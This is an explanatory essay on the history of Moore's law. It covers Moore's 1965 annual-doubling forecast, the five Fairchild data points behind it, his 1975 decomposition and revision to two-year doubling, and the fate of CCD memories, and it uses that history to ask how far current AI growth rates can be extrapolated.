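# Moore's 1965 annual doubling, its 1975 revision and the end of Dennard scaling, and what they imply for AI's current rates

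## Background: integrated circuits and how their improvement is measured

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the American chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and lengthened it to two years in 1975. Nothing in physics requires the pattern. Chip makers planned around keeping up with it, so the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short account of the forecast, treats it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Under rules that Robert Dennard's team at IBM published in 1974, a smaller transistor could also be faster without making the chip hotter. When that stopped working in the mid-2000s, processors' clock speeds stopped rising, but the number of components per chip kept growing.

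Researchers now report progress in artificial intelligence in the same form, as quantities that double every so many months, and much depends on whether those rates will last. The question here is what successive slowdowns in chip improvement imply about the rates now measured in AI. Chips are a useful case because the record is long and the slowdowns had different causes. Because chips are only one case, the causes matter more than the dates. A rate can fall because one contributor to it has reached its limit, or because the chips would otherwise overheat, and these causes have different implications for AI.

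### Transistors and integrated circuits

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. The kind in almost all modern chips has two contacts, the source and the drain, connected by a strip of silicon called the channel. An electrode called the gate sits on top of the channel. With no voltage on the gate, no current can cross the channel (Intel, *The Transistor, Explained*). A voltage on the gate draws electric charge into the channel, which lets current flow. In the older bipolar design, which the first integrated circuits used, a small current controls the switch instead of a gate voltage.

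Switches are enough to compute with, because on and off can stand for 1 and 0. If two switches are placed one after the other on the same wire, current passes only when both are on, which is the logical operation AND. Designers combine a few transistors into logic gates like this one (different from the transistor's electrode, which is also called a gate), then combine logic gates into circuits. A simple adding circuit takes fewer than 30 transistors, by Intel's count, and a processor contains millions or billions.

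An integrated circuit, or chip, holds transistors and the wiring between them on a single piece of silicon. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce had the idea independently in the late 1950s. Manufacturers make chips by photolithography. They expose a pattern on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, use the pattern to add or remove material, and repeat with the next pattern. Each round processes every component on the wafer, which the manufacturer then cuts into chips after the last round.

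The connections between transistors mattered as much as the transistors themselves. In computers built from vacuum tubes, the transistor's predecessor, workers soldered each connection by hand, and any joint could fail. *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, credits photolithography with making connections essentially free and several orders of magnitude more reliable. The Council thought that without this improvement, most later transistors would have been too expensive and unreliable to be worth having.

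Moore (1995) recalled in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that one of the first integrated circuits of the modern flat type held four transistors and six resistors. He counted all ten as components, a term that covers transistors, resistors (which limit current), diodes (which pass current one way) and capacitors (which store charge). Later counts include only transistors.

### Why more components on a chip made each one cheaper

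The saving comes from costs that do not depend on how many components the chip contains. A piece of silicon of a given size costs about the same to process whether it carries ten components or twenty. The package, which consists of the case and the metal leads that connect the chip to the rest of the machine, also costs about the same, and in 1965 it cost far more than the silicon inside it. For simple circuits, the cost per component was therefore nearly inversely proportional to the number of components, as Moore (1965) wrote in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*.

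The limit is yield, the share of finished chips that work. One bad component can spoil a whole chip, so a fuller chip is more likely to end up as scrap. Moore gave no formula for this, but a toy model has the right shape. Let the silicon and package cost F, and let each of N components work with probability p, independently of the others. A fraction p^N of the chips then works, and each component on a working chip costs

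F / (N × p^N).

If one component in fifty fails, the cost per component is lowest on a chip with about 50 components. On a chip with ten, each component costs 2.2 times as much, because the cost of the package is spread over too few of them. On a chip with 200, each costs about five times as much, because fewer than two such chips in a hundred work. (In 1965, Moore gave 50 as the actual figure. The 2 percent failure rate is chosen to reproduce it and is not historical data.) If the failure rate falls to one in a thousand, the cost per component is lowest at about 1,000 components, and each costs a twentieth of what it did on the 50-component chip.

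Better manufacturing therefore lowers the minimum cost per component and raises the number of components per chip at which that minimum occurs. Moore's 1965 forecast was about this number. He later explained that, in practice, it was close to the largest number on any chip for sale, because the cost per component rises so steeply beyond the minimum that nobody would go far past it.

Smaller components are the other route to a lower cost. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, writes the cost of a transistor as a product:

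cost per transistor = processing cost per unit area of working silicon × area per transistor.

Each process generation, a step in manufacturing to finer features, has typically shrunk the smallest dimension to about 0.7 times its previous size. Area is proportional to the square of length, and 0.7 squared is 0.49, so each transistor takes up about half as much silicon. If processing a square millimetre costs the same as before, each transistor costs about half as much.

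### Five quantities under one name

Moore remarked that by 1995 "Moore's law" had come to mean almost anything in the semiconductor industry that forms a roughly straight line when plotted on semi-logarithmic paper. At least five quantities need to be distinguished.

Moore used "complexity" to mean the number of components per chip. Cost per component does not necessarily fall as this number rises, because a manufacturing process that fits more transistors on a chip can also cost more per transistor.

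Clock frequency is the number of cycles a processor completes per second, several billion in recent machines. It depends on how fast the transistors switch, the wiring, the voltage, and how finely the designers have divided the work into steps. A processor's clock frequency can therefore rise without any improvement in its transistors.

Power is the rate at which a chip takes in electrical energy, which is also the rate at which cooling must remove heat from it. It equals the energy per operation times the number of operations per second. A chip that does twice as many operations per second, at half the energy each, draws the same power. If the energy per operation falls more slowly than the speed rises, power goes up. The National Research Council points out that the buyer then pays both to supply the extra energy and to remove it as heat. The most important measure for cooling is power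 density, the power per unit of chip area.

Single-thread performance is how fast a processor runs one sequential program. Three things determine it, and they fit together like this:

running time = number of instructions / (instructions per cycle × cycles per second).

A program of 10 billion instructions takes two seconds on a processor that completes 1.25 instructions per cycle at 4 billion cycles per second. The National Research Council's summary describes performance as the product of all three terms, which cannot be right for instruction count, because more instructions make a program slower. Clock frequency alone is a poor measure of performance. IBM's Power 7 processor could complete up to six instructions per cycle, but the Council put the sustained average of such processors at slightly more than one for many programs. Part of the reason is that processors had to wait for data.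 Fetching a number from main memory typically took more than 100 cycles, although small, fast memories on the chip hid much of the delay.

These quantities did not all slow at the same time. *48 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (2020), an update of a popular chart that Karl Rupp hosts, plots separate curves for transistors, clock frequency, power, single-thread performance and the number of cores, which are the independent processors on one chip. Flamm dates the stall in clock rates to about 2003 or 2004 and the first serious doubts about falling transistor costs to about 2012. Transistor counts were still growing exponentially when Rupp, in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, checked them against processors with 19 billion transistors. When Moore's law ended therefore depends on which quantity is meant.

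### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at N₀ and its doubling time is T months, then after t months it stands at

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T),

and its yearly factor is 2^(12/T). Three doubling times have gone by the name of Moore's law. Twelve months is the 1965 version and 24 months the 1975 version. Flamm traces the third, 18 months, to memory chips, which from the mid-1970s stored four times as much with each new generation, about every three years.

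| Doubling time | Factor per year | Factor after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.0 | 1,024 |
| 18 months | 1.59 | about 102 |
| 24 months | 1.41 | 32 |

The difference between annual growth factors of 1.41 and 1.59 is easy to ignore over one year, but it compounds. If the true doubling time is 24 months, a ten-year forecast that assumes 18 months will be too high by a factor of about three, and one that assumes 12 months will be too high by a factor of 32.

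The same formula also gives the doubling time from data. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 transistors per processor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. That is growth by a factor of about 25 million, or 24.6 doublings in 50 years, which makes the doubling time 2.03 years. The formula can also convert annual growth rates. The National Research Council found that computer performance on standard test programs grew by more than 50 percent a year from 1985 to 2004, and growth of exactly 50 percent a year means a doubling time of about 20.5 months.

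A doubling time calculated from two endpoints is an average, so it can hide a change in the growth rate. For example, a quantity that doubles every year for ten years and then every two years for another twenty doubles 20 times in 30 years. That averages one doubling every 18 months, although the quantity never grew at that rate.

This is one reason to plot the whole series, and to plot it on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 1,000 to 2,000 is as tall as the step from 1 million to 2 million. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains that steady exponential growth then makes a straight line. The slope of the line is the number of doublings per year, so a slowdown appears as a bend. On an ordinary axis, the same data would stay near the bottom of the chart for decades and then rise steeply at the right-hand edge, and a change from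 one doubling a year to one every two years would be hard to see.

Even so, people misread these lines. Brenner (2001), in *More on Moore's Law*, noticed a published chart of Intel processors from the early 1970s to the late 1990s whose line doubled about every 26 months. Its caption described growth by a factor of four every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months. Over 25 years, the faster rate produces about 35 times as much growth.

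### Growth from several factors at once

Most of the quantities above are products of other quantities. The number of components on a chip is the chip's area times the number of components per unit of area. Single-thread performance, for a given program, is clock frequency times instructions per cycle. When factors multiply, their logarithms add, and a doubling is one unit on a base-2 logarithmic scale. The number of doublings in a product is therefore the sum of the doublings in its factors. Doublings per year add in the same way, but doubling times do not.

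Flamm's equation for transistor cost gives a worked case, with figures that Intel showed its investors in 2015. Between its 2002 and 2010 process generations, Intel's processing cost per unit area rose 1.64-fold, or 0.7 doublings. The area per transistor fell to 0.15 of its starting value, or 2.7 halvings. Subtract one from the other and the cost per transistor should have halved twice, to about a quarter. Intel's own figure was 0.24. (The area figures shrink by the same percentage at every step, and Flamm suspects that they are a long-run trend rather than measured averages. The arithmetic holds either way.)

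Adding up doublings also shows what happens when one factor stops improving. Suppose a quantity is the product of three factors. Two of them double every four years, which is a quarter of a doubling a year each, and the third doubles every two years, which is half a doubling a year. The quantity then doubles every year, or grows 1,024-fold in a decade. If the third factor reaches a ceiling, the total rate drops to half a doubling a year, or 32-fold in a decade, although the other two factors have not slowed. Moore's 1975 revision rested on reasoning of this kind. Until the drop, the total would follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and the line would not show that half of the growth came from a factor near its limit.

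## 1959 to 1965: the five data points behind annual doubling

Moore published his first forecast on April 19, 1965, in the 35th anniversary issue of *Electronics*, a trade magazine. The editors had asked him to predict the next ten years of the semiconductor components industry. Integrated circuits were only a few years old, and many customers did not want them. Moore recalled in 1995 that many engineers still preferred to design their own circuits and expected chip makers to supply only the transistors and diodes. He wanted to persuade them that integrated circuits would become the cheap way to build electronics.

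The article began as a 19-page internal Fairchild paper, Moore's *The future of integrated electronics* (1965). Laws (2015), in *Moore's Law@50*, writes that its purpose was to encourage customers to adopt the newest chips. The forecast was therefore partly a sales argument. Moore told an interviewer, in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, that he noticed the doubling only while he was writing. How he collected the data is hard to reconstruct, because his notebook for 1963 to 1965 is missing.

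### The chip size at which a component costs least

Moore wanted to forecast the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost per component. He plotted cost per component against the number of components per chip as a U-shaped curve. The curve is high on the left because few components share the package, and high on the right because many chips fail.

As manufacturing improved, the bottom of the U moved down and to the right. Moore put the minimum at about ten components for 1962. In his 1965 article, he put it at 50 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, provided that manufacturers could sell such large circuits in moderate quantities. The 1970 chip would therefore have 20 times as many components as the 1965 chip and cost twice as much in total.

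These costs were Moore's own estimates, and nobody could have checked them against market prices. According to the Computer History Museum's *CORE 2015*, Moore's colleague Robert Noyce decided in 1964 to sell Fairchild's simplest chips for less than they cost to make. He expected the low prices to bring in large orders, which would bring down the cost.

The component counts at the minima of the cost curves double slightly less often than once a year. They grow from 10 to 50 in three years, doubling every 15 or 16 months, and from 50 to 1,000 in the next five, doubling every 14 months. Five more years at the second rate would give 20,000 components in 1975, less than a third of the article's famous prediction of 65,000. These rates are too rough to support a strong conclusion, because all three counts are round numbers. Annual doubling from 50 would give 1,600 in 1970, which is not far from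 "about 1,000" on a logarithmic axis.

The famous figure came from a second graph, which Mollick (2006), a history of the forecast, describes as a line through the minimum points of the cost curves. Moore, however, said he plotted real devices, reasoning that the most complex chip available would never be far past the cheapest size. The points are therefore a proxy for the quantity he was forecasting.

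### From one transistor to 65,000 components

Moore did not name the devices he plotted, and for more than fifty years nobody knew for certain which they were. In *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, Laws (2019) identified them from a handwritten note by Moore that had belonged to Harry Sello, a Fairchild colleague. Sello had assembled a set of chips in 1967 to illustrate the trend for one of Moore's talks. Laws matched the note to a photograph of those chips and counted their components, mostly from the circuit diagrams on old data sheets.

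Of the first five devices, all but the one for 1963 match the plotted points. The 1963 chip in the photograph has 33 components, but Moore's point is at 4.2 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, or 18 components. Laws thinks the original was probably a different Fairchild part, with ten transistors and eight resistors, and that Sello could not find one for the photograph. The table uses 18 for that year and takes the other counts from EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices*.

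| Year | Fairchild device | Components | Base-2 logarithm | Exact annual doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | single planar transistor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1962 | logic gate | 7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 1963 | half shift register (probably) | 18 | 4.2 | 16 |
| 1964 | flip-flop, which stores one bit | 34 | 5.1 | 32 |
| 1965 | decade counter | 58 | 5.9 | 64 |
| 1966 | four-bit shift register | 125 | 7.0 | 128 |
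| 1967 | gate array | 264 | 8.0 | 256 |

The last two chips came after the article. The 1965 chip was not yet on sale when Moore plotted it. *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore 2006) describes it as a laboratory device of about sixty components that Fairchild would soon introduce.

Moore's line starts at 2⁰, or one component, in 1959. Six doublings in six years bring it to 2⁶, or 64, in 1965, and ten more bring it to 2¹⁶, or 65,536, in 1975, which Moore rounded to 65,000. He extended the line rather than doubling the count of the chip he had, since ten doublings from 58 components give about 59,000 and ten from 50 give about 51,000. The vertical axis showed only the exponents, so the line rose from 6 to 16 over the decade. Moore later admitted that this made it hard to see that he was going from sixty components to sixty thousand.

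In the article, Moore expected the rate to hold in the short term, "if not to increase." He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason why it should not stay nearly constant for at least ten years. The 1965 wording is more confident than his account thirty years later, when he said that he had not expected much precision and had mainly wanted to show that the technology had a future.

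Moore's forecast was not the boldest of its time. At a conference in 1964, Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer, which Moore thought ridiculous. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that the industry would be making 750 million gates a year in about ten years, and Lester Hogan of Motorola predicted that a processed wafer would cost $10. Moore later combined the three predictions and found that the whole industry's yearly output would have needed 3,000 wafers and cost $30,000 to make, so at least one prediction had to be wrong. Haggerty's was far too low, although Moore had found him the most perceptive panelist. Informed people disagreed enormously in 1964, and a forecast that later proved nearly right can look better founded than it was.

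### Why Moore thought such a chip could be built

Moore also argued from the manufacturing methods of the day, starting with component size, because a trend line alone could not show that the predicted chips could be made. Fairchild could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch (two mils) apart, centre to centre, and a two-mil square could also hold a resistor or a few diodes in place of a transistor. That spacing allows 500 components per inch, or 250,000 per square inch, so 65,000 components would cover about a quarter of a square inch. They would fit on a wafer one inch across, which has an area of nearly 0.8 square inches. The planar transistor of 1959 was a disc 30 mils across, covering the area of about 175 two-mil squares.

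By this calculation, the forecast required a larger chip and closer packing, but not smaller components. Closer packing was the harder condition to meet because Moore's figure left no room for wiring between components. He expected the wires to run above the components in several layers of metal separated by insulating films, an approach engineers were already working on. He did not think manufacturers would have to replace optical printing with electron beams, which researchers were studying as a way to make finer patterns.

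Critics' main objection was yield. Moore recalled that only 10 to 20 percent of individual transistors worked at the time. Even at 20 percent, a chip that needed all eight of its transistors to work would succeed 0.2⁸ of the time, or about once in 390,000 attempts, so a chip with 65,000 components seemed absurd.

The arithmetic assumes that transistors fail independently, and they do not. Chris Mack, a lithography specialist, explains the mistake in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. Defects take up space and land on the wafer like spattered paint, so one flaw can ruin two neighbouring transistors at once. A second transistor placed right beside the first therefore adds little risk. An eight-transistor chip turned out to have about the same yield as a single transistor. (The formula F / (N × p^N) in the background section assumes independence too, so it gets the shape of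 the cost curve right but overstates how quickly yield falls.)

Moore reported in the article, without discussing defects, that ordinary integrated circuits already had yields comparable to those of individual devices. He argued that nothing in physics kept yields below 100 percent, since chip making has no barrier like the equilibrium that can stop a chemical reaction short of completion. Packages cost so much more than silicon that manufacturers had no incentive to improve yields further, but he thought engineering effort would raise them whenever that made economic sense. This is a good answer to anyone who thought large chips were impossible, but the forecast was about speed, and Moore did not estimate how fast yields would improve.

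Moore dealt with heat in one paragraph. He wrote that a fast computer shrunk to the volume of its components would glow, but a chip is flat, so every source of heat is close to a surface that can be cooled. Most of the power goes into charging and discharging the wires, and short wires need less of it. He also wrote that smaller dimensions would let a circuit run faster at the same power per unit area, which anticipated the scaling rules Dennard's team worked out nine years later.

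Moore was less sure that large chips would always be worth making. The manufacturer has to spread a chip's design cost over many identical copies or reduce it by automating the design. He wrote that building large systems from smaller, separately packaged chips might be cheaper.

### How much the five points can show

A least-squares fit to the five plotted values gives 1.00 doublings a year and reaches about 64,000 components in 1975, so Moore's line matched his data.

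The 1959 point is the hardest of the five to justify, because it represents a single transistor rather than an integrated circuit. Moore justified including it by saying that the planar transistor was the basis of the technology. But a transistor is one component by definition, so the point contains no information about how many components it was economical to put on a chip. Transistors sold before 1959 also counted as one component each, so starting the plot with one of them would have given a slower average rate of growth.

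The table shows what happens when that point is dropped. The 95 percent ranges assume that the points scatter independently around a straight line.

| Points used | Doublings per year | 95% range | Components in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.00 | 0.88 to 1.12 | 64,000 |
| Without 1959 | 1.01 | 0.59 to 1.42 | 68,000 |
| Without 1959, with 10 components in 1962 | 0.85 | 0.77 to 0.94 | 22,000 |
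| The six chips from 1962 to 1967 | 1.01 | 0.91 to 1.11 | 70,000 |

Without the transistor, the best estimate barely changes, but the range becomes more than three times as wide. Over ten years, the lower end means growth by a factor of about 60 and the upper end by a factor of about 19,000. The four integrated circuits were therefore consistent with annual doubling, but also with much slower growth, such as doubling every 18 months (0.67 doublings a year).

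The third row uses ten components for the first integrated circuit on Moore's graph, the number he remembered. Laws's identification gives seven, which is probably right because it agrees with the plotted point. Using ten instead of seven cuts the 1975 forecast to a third. The row's narrow 95 percent range would also exclude annual doubling, but a range calculated from four points is not worth much. With the 1959 transistor included, the same change lowers the forecast only to about 61,000, because the transistor holds the early end of the line in place.

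There is also the question of how far ahead a short record can be projected, even if the underlying rate stays the same. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model progress as an average yearly rate plus a random shock each year. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year is not automatically made up later. If the shocks have a standard deviation of K and the forecaster has m yearly changes to learn from, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

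K² × (τ + τ²/m),

measured in natural logarithms. The first term comes from shocks that have not happened yet, and the second from misjudging the average rate. (The error is larger if the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few years.) They tested the approach on the costs of 53 technologies, making forecasts from past dates with only five yearly changes to go on. The errors grew with time roughly as the model predicts, once they allowed for shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next.

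Farmer and Lafond estimate K at 0.24 for transistor prices. Applying that estimate to component counts gives only a rough idea of the forecast error. With six years of data and a ten-year horizon, the typical error is a factor of about 3.5 in either direction. For a forecast of 65,000 components, that gives a range of about 19,000 to 220,000, and the result should fall outside it about one time in three. Even if the average rate were known perfectly, the typical error would still be a factor of about two. The most complex chip that Moore plotted in 1975, a memory with about 32,000 components, was well inside the range. The calculation doesn't allow for a change in the underlying rate, such as the one Moore forecast that year.

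### Growth from a very low base

Doubling the number of components on a chip is easier when the number is small. Fairchild's leading chip gained 16 components between 1963 and 1964, whereas staying on Moore's line between 1974 and 1975 required adding more than 32,000.

Some of the early gains came from combining existing products. The 1963 device was half of a shift-register stage, and according to EEJournal, a customer needed two of them and an inverter to build one flip-flop. The 1964 device was a complete flip-flop with 34 components, slightly less than twice the 1963 device's 18. Fairchild used a newer type of circuit for it, but most of that year's doubling came from putting on one chip what had previously taken three. Electronic equipment in 1964 was full of separate parts that could be combined this way. Five component counts could not show how long these opportunities would last,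 or how much of the growth depended on them.

Small numbers also make the yearly rate jump around. The leading chip grew 2.6-fold from 1962 to 1963, 1.9-fold the next year and 1.7-fold the year after. Someone looking only at the integrated circuits in 1965 could reasonably have concluded that growth was slowing. But growth was about 2.2-fold in 1966 and 2.1-fold in 1967.

The low base explains only part of the pattern. The yearly additions also grew, roughly in proportion to the number of components already on the chip. If Fairchild had added the same number every year, it would have needed 9.5 a year to get from 1 in 1959 to 58 in 1965. At that rate, the 1962 chip would have had about 30 components instead of seven, and the 1967 chip would have had 77 instead of 264.

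The later chips are also the best evidence for Moore's line, because he drew it before they existed. The five-point fit predicts 126 components in 1966 and 252 in 1967, and the counts were 125 and 264. This is still not an independent test, because Sello picked the chips to illustrate the trend for Moore's talk. Laws also had to estimate one of the counts from a microscope photograph.

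## 1975: why Moore forecast a slower doubling

Moore, by then at Intel, returned to his forecast in a 1975 talk at the International Electron Devices Meeting. Over the previous ten years, the most complex chips had stayed close to the line he drew in 1965, with little sign in the data that growth was about to slow. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) forecast a slowdown anyway. He split the growth into three contributions, asked how much further each could go, and concluded that one of them was nearly used up.

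### Three contributions to the growth

Moore's trend line rose about 65,000-fold, or 16 doublings, between 1959 and 1975, and he took that rise as the total growth he had to explain. The largest chip on his chart had only about 32,000 components.

Some of the growth came from larger chips. The area of the most complex chips rose about 20-fold between the planar transistor of 1959 and the memory chip that supplied the 1975 point. Chips could grow only as fast as manufacturers reduced defects per unit of area. Among the improvements, Moore later singled out optical projection, which replaced printing with the patterned mask in contact with the wafer.

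Finer patterns contributed more. The integrated circuits of 1961 had lines about 25 micrometres wide and the 1975 memory had 5-micrometre lines, which would allow 25 times as many components per unit of area. Moore fitted an exponential trend to the average widths of lines and gaps, and got a 32-fold gain for the full 16 years.

Larger chips and finer lines together account for a factor of 20 × 32 = 640. That leaves a factor of about 100, which Moore attributed to "circuit and device cleverness." Converted to doublings, the three contributions add up to 16:

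| Contribution | Increase, 1959 to 1975 | Doublings | Share of doublings | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 27% | 1.21 |
| Finer lines and gaps | 32 | 5.0 | 31% | 1.24 |
| Cleverness | about 100 | 6.7 | 42% | 1.34 |
| Total | about 65,000 | 16 | 100% | 2.0 |

Moore measured the area and the line widths, but he calculated the contribution of cleverness by dividing the total gain by the gains from those two, so any error in them affects it too. The result depends heavily on his decision to leave the 1959 transistor out of the line-width trend, which he made because nobody had tried to give it the finest features they could etch. Its narrowest metal line was three mils wide and its gaps were five mils, an average of about 100 micrometres. If Moore had measured the improvement from that width, finer lines would have accounted for roughly a 400-fold gain and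 cleverness for only about an eightfold one. Losing cleverness would then have lengthened the doubling time from 12 months to only about 15.

A check that leaves out the transistor supports Moore's choice. Component counts doubled 12.2 times between the seven-component chip of 1962 and the 32,000-component memory of 1975. At their trend rates, larger chips and finer lines account for 7.6 of those doublings, which leaves 38 percent for cleverness, close to the 42 percent in the table.

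### How designers used up the spare area

Most of the surface of an early integrated circuit did no computing. Components shared one piece of silicon, so designers had to surround them with isolation, structures that stop current from leaking between them. Wiring took up more space, and many components were larger than manufacturers' printing accuracy required. Moore's "cleverness" refers to the gradual removal of this excess area. Engineers found more compact ways to isolate components and moved from bipolar transistors to MOS transistors, which are controlled by a gate and pack more tightly.

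The 1975 memory was much denser than Moore had assumed in 1965, when he allowed four square mils per component. His area trend implies a chip of about 35,000 square mils in 1975. If the memory was near that size, each of its 32,000 components took up about one square mil, including wiring, and the chip was about a seventh of the size he had imagined for 65,000 components.

Gains from removing waste end once no waste is left. To argue for a slowdown, Moore had to show that this limit was near, and his evidence was the 1975 memory chip, a charge-coupled device (CCD). A CCD holds each bit as a small packet of electric charge and passes the packets along a row.

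Kornstein's *The CCD Memory in Microcomputer Systems* describes how Intel's version worked. The chip had 64 rows of 256 cells, or 16,384 bits (16K). Each row is a channel of silicon crossed by closely spaced gates. A positive voltage on a gate creates a region in the silicon underneath that can hold a packet of electrons, and the presence or absence of a packet represents a 1 or a 0. To move the packet, the circuit raises the voltage on the next gates, so the charge spreads beneath them. It then lowers the voltage on the original gate, which pushes the charge forward. The same clock signals drive every row, so all the packets on the chip move together.

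Because charge passes directly from beneath one gate to beneath the next, the cells in a CCD need no source, drain or metal contacts of their own. Only the ends of each row need connections. Contacts take up a lot of area because designers must leave a margin around each one in case successive patterns do not line up exactly. The gates in a CCD sit side by side at the minimum spacing, and Moore later wrote that this left no wasted space to remove.

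Moore did not claim that the ceiling had been reached exactly. He thought better packing was unlikely to contribute as much as another factor of four, and then only in circuits where data moves in a line, as it does in a CCD. He gave no derivation, but figures from a competitor make the number look reasonable. Amelio, in *Device Design for CCD Digital Memory*, a paper from Fairchild's research laboratory, reports that the usual designs needed at least two gates per bit, and that memory cells covered 50 to 60 percent of a CCD chip. A newer arrangement could store between three and seven bits with only one more gate than there were bits. Moving from two gates per bit to that arrangement gains a factor of 1.5 to 1.75. Covering the entire chip with cells, which is impossible because the chip also needs circuits to read and refresh the data, would gain at most another factor of two. The product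 is between 2.5 and 3.5. (This counts bits, whereas Moore's limit was on components, so the comparison is rough.)

### Why the other two contributions could continue

Moore then looked for similar limits on chip area and line width and found none close at hand. Extending the area trend to 1980 gave a chip 0.3 inches square, which would fit easily on the three-inch wafers then in use. Larger chips required fewer defects, but he saw nothing fundamental about the defects that ruin chips, so manufacturers could keep reducing them as long as the savings justified the effort.

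Researchers had already made individual transistors with dimensions below one micrometre, so Moore expected no basic problem with line width until lines and gaps averaged a micrometre or less. Going from 5 micrometres to 1 would increase density 25-fold, enough for about 15 more years at the existing rate. Printing such fine lines might require electron beams or X-rays instead of light, and work on both suggested to him that the necessary resolution would be available.

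### The rate without cleverness

Without cleverness, the remaining growth is the product of the other two factors. A 640-fold increase is 9.3 doublings, and 9.3 doublings in 16 years make

16 × 12 / 9.3 = 20.6 months per doubling,

or growth of 50 percent a year. Moore's paper, however, forecast that the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade. He explained the difference twenty years later. Area and line width had supplied "more like 60 percent" of the progress, but Moore did not trust the data enough to insist on the figure, so he called it half. Half a doubling a year is a doubling every two years. The best-known number in the history of the chip industry is therefore a rounded one, and his own data pointed to a somewhat faster rate.

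Moore's 60 percent was the share of the doublings that came from area and line width. Together they gave 0.6 doublings a year, which is growth of 52 percent a year, or a doubling every 20 months. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) first calculates, correctly, that they gave growth of 50 percent a year. It then mistakenly raises this to 60 percent, based on Moore's later account, and arrives at a doubling time of about 18 months. The popular 18-month figure has other origins, and Moore's decomposition does not support it.

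### Why he expected a delay

Moore's 1975 chart showed annual doubling continuing for about five more years before slowing. The remaining factor of four from cleverness gives almost exactly this delay. Cleverness had been contributing 0.42 doublings a year, and at that pace the two remaining doublings would last 4.8 years, until about 1980.

In his later accounts, Moore gave a more practical reason, which was that he knew what Intel was about to sell. Intel was nearly ready to announce a 64K CCD memory and was working on a 256K version. Each would hold four times as much as the one before, so annual doubling from the 16K chip of 1975 could continue if they arrived by 1977 and 1979. The two explanations are compatible. At their trend rates, larger chips and finer lines would increase the number of components about fivefold in four years. Reaching a sixteenfold increase would require a further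 factor of 3.2 from packing, which is within Moore's limit of four.

The delay made a large difference to the forecast. The table starts from the 32,000 components of the 1975 memory.

| Assumption | Components in 1980 | Components in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual doubling throughout | 1.0 million | 34 million |
| Annual doubling until 1980, then every two years | 1.0 million | 5.9 million |
| Every 20.6 months from 1975 | 247,000 | 1.9 million |
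| Every two years from 1975 | 185,000 | 1.0 million |

Moore's prediction of "several million components" within ten years fits the second row. Five extra years of annual doubling raise every later value by a factor of 5.7. Doubling every 20.6 months instead of every two years raises the 1985 value by a factor of only 1.8, and would take about 30 years to reach a factor of 5.7. For anyone planning a product in the next decade, the date the slowdown began mattered more than its size.

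### Which chips the 1975 chart counted

In 1965 Moore used the most complex chips as a proxy for the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component. His 1975 chart again showed the most complex chips on sale, but he did not estimate the cost-minimizing number. Moore (1979) called the curve "essentially the envelope" of the growth in complexity and noted that most new circuits fell well below it. The complexity of a typical chip could therefore have followed a different trend.

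The last point was also an unusual product, a CCD memory. This is about the easiest kind of chip to fill with components, since it repeats one very simple cell thousands of times. Moore counted two components per bit, so the chip's 16,384 bits became 32,000 components. Semiconductor Digest counts only 16,000 transistors in the same chip. At one doubling a year, the choice between these counts shifts the point by a year. Even with Moore's higher count, the chip had half the components needed to stay on the 1965 line, so it was a year late.

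In his 1975 paper, Moore based the slower forecast on the limit on packing. The Computer History Museum instead says, in a short account, that he slowed it because the newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memories. The paper contains no such argument. More microprocessors in the sample might have lowered the average, but Moore was plotting the most complex chips, and he thought they still fitted annual doubling.

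### What happened to the charge-coupled memories

Many people in the industry shared Moore's confidence in CCDs. Amelio expected 64K CCD chips to store three or four times as many bits per unit of area as their main rival, dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), at a quarter of the price per bit. He predicted that by 1980 manufacturers would ship more bits of CCD memory each year than of any other semiconductor memory.

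Amelio thought CCD memories needed to cost between a quarter and a half as much as random-access memory to be worth using, because they were slower. A DRAM can fetch any bit directly, whereas a CCD has to shift its rows until the right bit reaches the end. Amelio gives an average wait of about half a millisecond. Designers therefore saw CCDs as a replacement for magnetic disks and drums.

The next problem was soft errors, random losses of data in chips that were otherwise undamaged. Traces of radioactive material in a chip's package emit alpha particles, and a single particle can release enough charge in the silicon to change a stored bit. Rauch's *terrestrial radiation induced soft errors in integrated circuits* dates the first unexplained failures, in an Intel DRAM, to the late 1970s, and their explanation by two Intel researchers, May and Woods, to 1978. CCDs were especially vulnerable.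 The same sensitivity makes them good image sensors, and they later became standard in digital cameras. Moore recalled that one particle could wipe out several bits. Intel used its CCDs to study the problem and sold no CCD memory after its first.

Soft errors, the only reason Moore mentions, are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Computer History Museum's *Innovative Ideas & Stepping Stones Part I* attributes the failure of CCD storage to magnetic disks, which quickly overtook it. The dates also leave a gap, because Moore described the 64K chip as about ready to announce in 1975, but May and Woods did not publish their explanation of the errors until 1978. Intel may have seen the errors well before it could explain them, or it may have had commercial doubts as well.

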